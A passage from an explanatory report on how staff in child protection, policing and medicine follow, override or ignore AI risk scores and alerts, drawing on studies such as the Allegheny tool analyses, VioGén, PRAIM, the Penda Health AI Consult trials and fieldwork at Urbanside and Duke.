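Cheng and colleagues (2022) used the county's records to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. After the county sent corrected data, they reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The tool alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

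The county never intended the tool to work alone, and the simulation assumed an investigation for every child the tool rated high risk, or 58% of all children. This was many more than staff investigated, which could have widened the gap between Black and white children. Investigating only the tool's mandatory group would still have left a gap of 11.7 points, because that group included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

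The racial finding still held in the corrected data, but another result was reversed. Cheng and colleagues had originally found the tool alone to be 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it. In the new analysis it was 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew any claim about which was better. The investigation rate for Black children also fell from 61.8% to 50.2%, only because the researchers had changed the dataset and the rules for excluding referrals. Anyone who uses logs to judge staff should first check that the logs cover only cases in which staff had a choice.

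*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared staff decisions before and after the tool's introduction. Referrals involving Black children had been 10.9 points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring referrals, most of which came under the default, the gap fell by 6 points. This is compatible with Cheng's result, since the gap could have been smaller for staff using the tool than for either staff without it or the tool alone. But the evidence for an improvement is mixed, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to build the tool and still work with the county.

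The faulty scores and Cheng's simulation both concern the first version of the tool. The county has since fixed the fault, stopped predicting repeat referrals, and changed the cut-offs for its protocols. It still uses the tool, according to its Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In 2024 the county planned to start giving screeners feedback on when their overrides improved or weakened decisions. Screeners had rarely learned what happened to the families they assessed. Families cannot check the decisions because they and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

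### Spain's one-way override

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer completes a questionnaire about the violence, threats and other circumstances, and VioGén assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it, according to the Eticas Foundation's 2022 external audit.

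Spanish officials told Satariano and Pifarré that police accept the risk level VioGén assigns in domestic violence cases about 95% of the time (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, *New York Times*, 2024). At the time, VioGén rated 83% of active cases as low or negligible risk, so an officer who failed to raise a level could leave a woman with little protection.

The Interior Ministry defended VioGén to the newspaper, saying that homicides are so rare that they are hard to predict and that the system has undoubtedly helped to reduce violence against women. Both points may be true, but neither explains why officers agree with the system so often. They may find the risk levels sensible, particularly as their own answers produce them. They may also be too busy to question the result, or afraid of being blamed if they do. In 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén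 2, which dropped the lowest risk category.

The one-way rule also prevents an officer who thinks a level is too high from recording that view as an override. She could answer the questionnaire differently to get a lower level, but the log would then show her agreeing with VioGén.

### Prompts that found cancers, and sepsis alerts

An AI tool can be useful even when staff reject most of its prompts. PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's breast-screening programme, included a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classed it as highly suspicious, the software marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reported that radiologists accepted 1,077 of 3,959 prompts, or 27%. The accepted prompts led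 to 541 women being called back for tests and 204 breast cancer diagnoses.

This 27% is not comparable with VioGén's 95%, because the safety net appeared only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, whereas the 95% includes all the cases in which the officer would have chosen the same level anyway. The 27% also does not show how many of the dismissed prompts were right, which would take years of follow-up to establish. Two radiologists read each mammogram, so the second might have found some of the 204 cancers without the prompt.

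Radiologists also overruled the AI when it had labelled mammograms normal, sending 8,032 of them for further discussion. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, while nearly 1,900 women had tests that found no cancer. About one recall in 95 found a cancer, compared with more than one in three after an accepted prompt. PRAIM linked each decision to its result, which is much more informative than counting overrides.

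Hospital alert logs can record whether clinicians evaluated an alert separately from whether they agreed with it. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analysed two years of sepsis alerts at five American hospitals. A doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Clinicians therefore confirmed about 34% of all alerts, evaluated another 55% but rejected them or left them unconfirmed, and never evaluated the remaining 11%. A single "override rate" of 66% would combine the last two groups, although a hospital would need to deal with them differently.

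Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Confirming the alert may have sped up treatment, but clinicians may also have confirmed the most obvious cases fastest, and the researchers' adjustments for severity might not fully account for this. The tool flagged 82% of sepsis cases. The other 18% had no alert to follow or override, so an alert log alone would not include them.

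### How a threshold moves the follow rate

Changing an alert threshold can change the follow rate even if staff behave as before. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients, a low threshold produced 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and a higher threshold produced 10 true and 20 false. Suppose nurses act on 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones at both settings. At the low threshold they act on about 34 of 114 alerts, or 30%. At the higher one they act on 13 of 30, or 43%. A manager might think the nurses trust the tool more, when their judgement is the same and they now respond to about nine deteriorating patients instead of 14.

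Two teams can also have the same follow rate but very different judgement. For example, a tool might recommend one of two actions and be right in 70% of cases. One team follows 90% of its correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones, so its overall follow rate is 66%. Another team follows 66% of both, perhaps because its members accept any recommendation when they are busy. The first team makes the right decision in 90% of cases and the second in about 56%.

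To tell the teams apart, their employer needs to know which recommendations were right. It could have experts review a random sample of cases where staff followed or overrode the AI, without seeing the AI's output, then compare the experts' answers with the staff's. That is expensive, and in child protection the experts may disagree. A cheaper first step is to look for individual workers who follow nearly everything or almost nothing, and ask them why.

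### Whether staff can still judge without the AI

People who review AI outputs need enough skill to recognise mistakes. If using the AI weakens that skill over time, reviewers will catch fewer of them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Because the centres were part of a trial, their doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

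Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth, and so searched less carefully when it was off. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. If they were less attentive on days without AI, a reminder or a little practice might restore their performance.

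The fall could also have had nothing to do with the AI. The study did not compare these doctors with others who never used it, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors were also busier, as the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests that something else, such as workload or a change in patients, lowered detection throughout the second period. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI reduced the doctors' skill, though it is a good reason to test for that effect.

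If the loss is real, it would do most harm when the AI misses something. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a worker corrects 40 of the 100 cases an AI gets wrong. If her ability to do so fell by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' detection rate did, she would correct 32. The follow rate would probably rise as she noticed fewer mistakes, and her manager could mistake this for growing confidence in a good tool.

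A log of AI-assisted work cannot show a decline in how well staff perform without the AI. To detect one, an employer would have to measure their unaided performance, using regular sessions with the AI switched off or test cases with known answers. The employer should start measuring before it introduces the tool, so that it has a baseline for comparison.

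## Trials in working clinics and child protection agencies

Logs record what staff did with an AI output, but not what they would have done without it. A randomised trial can estimate the difference. The organisation makes the tool available to randomly chosen staff, or for randomly chosen families, and compares their results with everyone else's.

A trial in a live service tests the staff and the roll-out along with the tool. Suppose 100 patients are about to get the wrong treatment. The AI flags 80 of them, clinicians see 90% of those alerts and act on half of the ones they see, and acting helps three patients in four. The tool then helps 27 patients. If training persuades clinicians to act on 80% of the alerts they see, the same tool helps 43. A disappointing result could therefore come from a weak model, alerts that nobody saw, staff who disagreed with them, or a treatment that makes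 little difference.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's replacement, AI Consult, which checks every visit automatically.

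Each time a clinician finishes a main field in the patient's record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem and produces a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

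Penda settled these details by trying them out. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For clinicians without access, the software ran in the background without displaying anything, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

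### Before and after the coaching

In the first month, clinicians had initial training but no continuing encouragement to use the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. This share started at 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, so seeing them had made almost no difference. A manager who had logs only from the clinicians with access could have wrongly concluded that they were complying, because at least 60% of their visits ended with no unresolved red alert.

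Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work. The software was often too slow to give feedback in time, and some clinicians wrote up their decisions after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians to complete the record during the visit.

From March, Penda also appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a peer champion, who showed colleagues how to use the tool well. Training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers told each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and how it ranked against their peers', and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

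Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction with AI Consult, March–April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These reductions imply that, in the second period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, so the evidence that clinicians responded to more alerts after March is stronger than the evidence that the tool's effect on errors grew.

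The coaching may not fully explain the better response, because Penda repaired the software at about the same time. In February, red alerts did not yet appear reliably, so a clinician could miss one for a reason that coaching would not fix. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Because of the fault, reviewers could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

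Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also has risks. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by rewording the note. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the measured improvement may be in record-keeping. The target should not be zero either, because clearing every alert would sometimes mean abandoning a sound decision. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green one, so the alerts were useful but a red one did not always indicate an error.

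The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that adds up to more than an hour over 20 patients. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

### Whether patients recovered better

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a further trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, this time designed to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms,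 needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. Adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

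The trial could have missed a modest reduction in treatment failures, because it was only large enough to detect a halving. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some benefits would also take more than 14 days to show. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described seeing a baby with what she thought was a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, where she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, the trial might have counted the visit as a success.

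Penda added no incentives or enforcement for this trial. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier 20%, which was a share of all visits, but they suggest that many useful alerts still had less effect than they could have.

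The trial may also have understated the tool's effect, because some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult shortly before. The trial began four days after the previous study ended, in the same network. In that study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Family physicians still rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better than the control group's.

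### A risk score in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool closely related to the one in Allegheny County, but with no default decision. The trial took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. As in Allegheny, each child gets a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home. The score relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and does not use the new allegation.

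The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. For each referral, the team heard the allegation read aloud, and then a member looked the family up in the tool. The screen showed the children's scores for half the households, chosen at random, and no scores for the rest, whose referrals the team handled as usual. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Using the scores was voluntary, but teams wrote them down for at least 73% of the children for whom they were available. The investigators who visited families did not receive the scores.

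Hospital records showed about 13 injury-related admissions per 100 children when teams could see the score, 21% fewer than the 17 when they could not. But a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining injuries with five other possible signs of maltreatment, such as exposure to drugs, was also slightly lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them.

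The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate within each range of scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer later hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

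A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words that placed events in time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefit was concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where teams recorded uncertainty in the notes. Perhaps the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's history, which left more time to ask whether something had changed. But Grimon and Mills could not rule out that a plain reminder to consider that history would also have helped.

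The workers' training fits this pattern of use, because it showed them what information the score left out. Before the trial, managers went through examples in which following the score would be a mistake. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would need an investigation whatever the score, while a child with a long history might score highly even though the new report did not meet the legal standard for abuse or neglect.

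Measuring how often teams followed the score would have missed the apparent benefit, because teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score. It would also have been a poor guide to whether the county needed a stricter rule. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was far above average when teams could not see the score, but only slightly above average when they could. Once teams had the score, making investigation the default for such children, as Allegheny did, would probably have prevented little further harm.

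Staff in Northampton County followed a score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised 4,752 child referrals there, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, with little change for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. The two trials give reasonable evidence that a risk score can help child protection staff. They do not establish that staff should follow it more often, since the Colorado teams apparently improved their decisions without following the score more often. The Colorado study also belongs to a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers, one of whom also developed the Colorado tool.

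### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A tool may recognise emergencies better than staff and still add little to their work. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* summarises a 2019 study of 108,607 recorded calls, in which software identified 84% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers identified 73%. The software took a median of 44 seconds, 10 seconds less than the dispatchers, but only about one in five of its alerts was correct.

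*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial of the software on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency service between September 2018 and December 2019. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher received an alert. The alerts did not significantly increase the share of confirmed cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised.

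An alert can help only if the dispatcher has not already recognised the cardiac arrest, and many of the arrests the software detected may have been obvious to dispatchers. Dispatchers may also have had good reason to doubt the alerts if most were false, as in the earlier study. The tool did not explain its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a dispatcher could check one only by questioning a frightened caller again.

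Besides switching the software on, the dispatch centre wrote an instruction on how to respond to an alert, according to the trial's registry entry on trials.co. The trial could not establish whether the instruction was poor, dispatchers did not follow it, or there were too few missed arrests for it to matter. Speech recognition has improved much since 2018, but a new system would still have to detect arrests that dispatchers miss and get them to act in time.

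### One detector in two Wisconsin organisations

A study from outside health and social care shows that two organisations can value the same model differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the researchers gave a state regulator and an environmental advocacy group a model that finds manure spread on farmland in satellite images. Manure spread in winter can wash into rivers, and Wisconsin largely bans big livestock farms from spreading it in February and March. Both organisations tried the model during those months in 2023.

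The regulator's head office looked through 533 detections and discarded those that seemed to be trees, buildings or other false alarms. Regional specialists then followed up 123 by visiting sites and contacting farmers, and confirmed manure at 64. The advocacy group skipped this screening and sent volunteers to see as many detections as possible. They visited 383 sites, could see 284 from public roads, and found manure at 93. Each organisation confirmed about 35% of the model's highest-confidence detections.

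Only 11 of the regulator's 64 confirmed cases clearly broke the law. In most of the others, the manure came from a smaller farm exempt from the ban, or a farmer had spread it before 1 February. Complaints from the public usually uncovered one or two violations a year, so 11 was a large increase, but regulators still doubted the work was worthwhile. The advocacy group was more enthusiastic because it also wanted evidence of harmful spreading that the law allowed.

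The model detected manure, but the regulator needed to find violations. To identify them, its specialists had to check the size of the farm and the date of spreading, which took considerable work. A hospital that buys a tool because it worked at another hospital could have the same problem. A score that helps a community team choose whom to telephone may be of little use to a ward deciding whom to discharge, even if it is equally accurate there.

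### What organisations did beyond installing the tool

| Organisation | Work beyond installation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penda Health | Repaired the software, changed when clinicians wrote notes, and added coaching, peer champions and individual feedback | Unresolved red alerts fell by about half and rated errors fell, but patients' recovery did not clearly improve |
| Colorado county | Trained teams on what the score left out and had them discuss each case | Signs of harm to children fell without more investigations |
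| Copenhagen dispatch centre | Wrote an instruction for responding to alerts | Recognition of cardiac arrest did not significantly improve |
| Wisconsin regulator | Screened detections centrally, then sent specialists to check for violations | Staff found more violations than usual but doubted the tool was worth the effort |
| Wisconsin advocacy group | Sent volunteers to check detections on the ground | The group wanted to continue |

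The tools, tasks and outcomes in the table differ too much to support the conclusion that coaching and training work while written instructions do not. The trials in Nairobi, Colorado and Copenhagen randomised who received the AI outputs, but not who received the coaching, training or instruction. Colorado's teams had the same training whether or not they could see a family's score, so the trial cannot show how much that training contributed. The Wisconsin study was not randomised.

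The Penda study comes closest to isolating the effect of a roll-out, because it used much the same tool before and after the coaching began. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts did little better at resolving them than clinicians who could not, so employers that budget only for software and an initial training session may see little benefit.

A larger organisation could test how it rolls out a tool for fairly little money. If it had 40 clinics, it could install the same working tool in all of them and randomly choose 20 to receive coaching and individual feedback. It should randomise whole clinics rather than individual staff, because coached staff would talk to their colleagues. It should judge the coaching by errors and patient outcomes, since staff can clear more alerts without giving better care.

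## Fieldwork in hospitals and general practice

Penda's managers learned why clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved by visiting the clinics and watching them work. Academic researchers use the same method for much longer, sitting beside staff for months, noting what they do with each AI output, and asking about it while the case is fresh. They can see a doctor open an AI's result and dismiss it within seconds, which an alert log may record as use.

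Researchers can do fieldwork in only a few places, so it cannot establish how common a behaviour is. Staff may also take more care when someone is watching. Fieldwork is better for learning how a behaviour arises, and a manager elsewhere can then check whether her own hospital has the same conditions. Comparing departments within one organisation helps because they share an employer, so any differences between them are more likely to come from the work itself.

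### Three AI tools in one radiology service

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, made such a comparison at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments. One used AI to help find lung cancer on CT scans, another to help find breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. All three tools had good published results, and none gave reasons for its answers.

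In each department, the radiologist formed her own judgement before looking at the AI's. The two usually differed, and because she could not tell why, seeing the AI's judgement often left her less certain.

The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements. If the tool had circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the surrounding slices of the scan, changed the contrast, and compared the spot with the patient's earlier scans. Then they accepted the tool's answer, rejected it or combined it with their own. In one case, the tool had marked three possible nodules (small growths) that the doctor had missed. He rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another doctor examined two unexpected marks and concluded that they showed normal bone. The radiologists felt more confident in their diagnosis after this check, even when they overruled the tool.

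The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marked area and moved on. The tool often marked tissue they had already judged harmless, and one said she would "blow so many things off". They were also not reassured when the tool left a worrying area unmarked. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment do seem to have been reassured, as they missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Perhaps Urbanside's radiologists were less easily reassured because they had already reached their own view.

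To assess bone age, radiologists compared the child's X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave its answer in years and months, such as "11 years 8 months", which they did not know how to interpret. When they disagreed with the AI, they looked again at the same X-ray and book, learned nothing new, and rarely changed their answer.

| Department | Workload | Material for checking a disagreement | Usual response |
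|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Heavy, with strong pressure to work quickly | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Investigated, and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast | Over 100 patients a day, less than three minutes each on average | Several mammogram views, earlier images, health records | Dismissed the AI's result after a brief look |
| Bone age | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 others | One X-ray and a textbook | Looked again and kept their own answer |

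### Why only the chest radiologists reconciled the two views

Time was clearly part of the reason. At three minutes each, 100 mammograms take five hours. If the AI disagreed on 60 of them and the radiologist spent two minutes investigating each, she would need another two hours. But the chest radiologists were also under heavy pressure, and they chose to spend the extra time.

They seem to have done so because the tool helped with what they found hardest. Nodules can be hidden behind ribs or look like blood vessels, and the chest radiologists worried constantly about missing one, so a circle on the scan was useful even without an explanation. Breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether an abnormality was cancer than finding it, and an unexplained mark did little to help them decide. The bone-age doctors had found their task fairly easy before they had the tool.

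Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the tool's usefulness, time pressure and the richness of the other evidence all affect whether professionals investigate disagreements with the tool. The three departments they studied differed in several of these respects at once, so the study cannot establish which matters most. Before buying a tool, a manager could still ask what staff will look at when they disagree with it and how long that will take.

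The study also cannot show that the chest radiologists' approach produced better diagnoses, because it lacked full information on what later happened to patients. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks. In one case, a radiologist was worried by an area the AI had not marked and called the patient back for more images. A week later, a colleague reviewed the new images and judged the area benign. Following the AI might have spared that patient a second visit, but doctors who assumed that every unmarked area was healthy would probably miss some cancers.

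Doctors in all three departments opened the AI's results and made the final decision, so each department formally had a human in the loop. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals do not relate the AI's answer to their own, the arrangement is closer to automation. That is true of a doctor who accepts an answer without thinking, but the breast and bone-age doctors mostly ignored the answers, so their hospital had bought tools that added work and seldom changed a diagnosis.

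Hospitals could instead stop asking doctors to reconcile an AI's opinion with their own on every case. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly separating the AI's work from the radiologist's. This could save the time that Urbanside's doctors spent on routine disagreements. It would also remove the doctor's check from any case handed to the AI, so the hospital would need good evidence that the AI could handle those cases alone.

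### What the published accuracy figures missed

Managers choosing a tool may know little about such differences between departments. In a separate 2021 study, the same team examined how hospital managers judged AI tools by their published accuracy. Accuracy here means how closely a tool's answers match a set of answers treated as correct, known as the ground truth. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that in many fields the ground truth is a collection of expert judgements that nobody has firmly checked against outside evidence. A tool can therefore score well by matching opinions that the experts themselves were somewhat unsure of.

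Published accuracy figures do not measure much of what experts do to deal with doubt. Urbanside's radiologists compared old scans, read the patient's history, and ordered more images when they could not decide. A tool that gives one answer about one image does not replace this work, and may add to it.

The bone-age tool agreed with radiologists much more often in published tests than in daily use, because the tests counted agreement differently. In the tests, the tool and the radiologists agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was "normal" or "abnormal". At Urbanside, doctors compared the ages themselves, and the tool's estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. If a doctor says eight and the tool says nearly ten, both ages may fall within the normal range, in which case the published tests would count them as agreeing.

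A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. But the bone-age doctors clearly wanted explanations, and kept guessing which bones the tool was using. The tool's underlying algorithm could have produced a map of the areas that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Experiments on explanations suggest that such a map might not have made the doctors more accurate, though it would have given them something to look at besides the same X-ray.

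### Nurses who telephoned the doctors

At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, the staff who received the AI's alerts had to persuade someone else to act, whereas Urbanside's radiologists could act on the AI's answer themselves. Duke's Sepsis Watch app estimates which emergency department patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital assigned its rapid response nurses to monitor the app, and they telephoned the emergency doctor responsible for the patient's treatment.

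These calls were awkward because a nurse from another team was telling a doctor that one of his patients might be in danger, based on a score she could not explain. The *WIRED* article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

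*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the nurses made the system work by thinking about how to present a risk score so that a doctor would listen, managing the difference in rank, and absorbing the irritation when a call went badly. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also used what they knew of the emergency team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the new tool had disrupted established ways of sharing information and the nurses had to mend them.

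Little of this work would appear in a log, which might record an alert at 2.10 and antibiotics at 2.50 but not the conversation in between. A hospital that credited the software alone for the faster treatment could easily cut the nurses' hours and lose the benefit. A nurse who made 15 such calls in a shift, each taking six minutes including checking the patient's record, would need an hour and a half. To get the same benefit, another hospital would need the software, that much nursing time, and nurses its doctors would listen to.

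Elish had earlier co-written a paper about the Duke tool, *The Human Body is a Black Box*, with its developers, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019). That connection probably gave her better access, and her attention to the nurses' burden suggests it did not lead her to promote the software. Her study covers nurses at one hospital and does not measure whether their calls saved lives.

*AI on the Front Lines* (Kellogg, Sendak and Balu, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022) describes a different tool at Duke that failed within three weeks. Leaders of the intensive care unit wanted to reduce overcrowding, and research had shown that patients with a certain type of heart attack did not need intensive care. Developers spent a year building a tool to help emergency doctors identify these patients and send them elsewhere. But the doctors resented advice from people they felt did not understand their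 department, and one said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job". They also had to enter data in a system outside their usual routine.

The intensive care unit would have had most of the benefit, while the emergency doctors did the extra work. Sepsis Watch had a similar imbalance, but rapid response nurses took on the work that doctors might otherwise have refused. Doctors may be in a better position than nurses to refuse. An employer that looks only at whether a tool stayed in use could mistake the nurses' willingness to do the extra work for evidence that the tool was easy to use.

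### An alert that became an order

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a hospital nurse in Nevada, describes trying to stop a colleague from acting on an alert, whereas nurses at Duke struggled to get doctors to act on one. Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

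This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. The alert may have been right about sepsis. Hart disputed the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, and could do so only by disobeying a senior colleague. A more junior nurse, or one on a shift with no doctor nearby, might have given the fluids.

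The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. That principle would not have settled this argument, because Hart and the charge nurse were both nurses. A hospital could instead write into its sepsis protocol that any nurse who sees a reason not to give fluids should pause and call a doctor. Under that rule, Hart would have been following procedure when he objected.

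Protocols can also take up time staff need for checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every one. This took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously, monitors them continuously and leaves decisions to care teams.

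### The AI Now study of nurses

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) covers a wider range of AI tools. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation openly critical of the AI industry. They examine three tools in depth: Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and the charting tools in Epic, a widely used patient record system. They also list the other AI technologies nurses encounter in a typical day, leaving out older scores that add up points by fixed rules.

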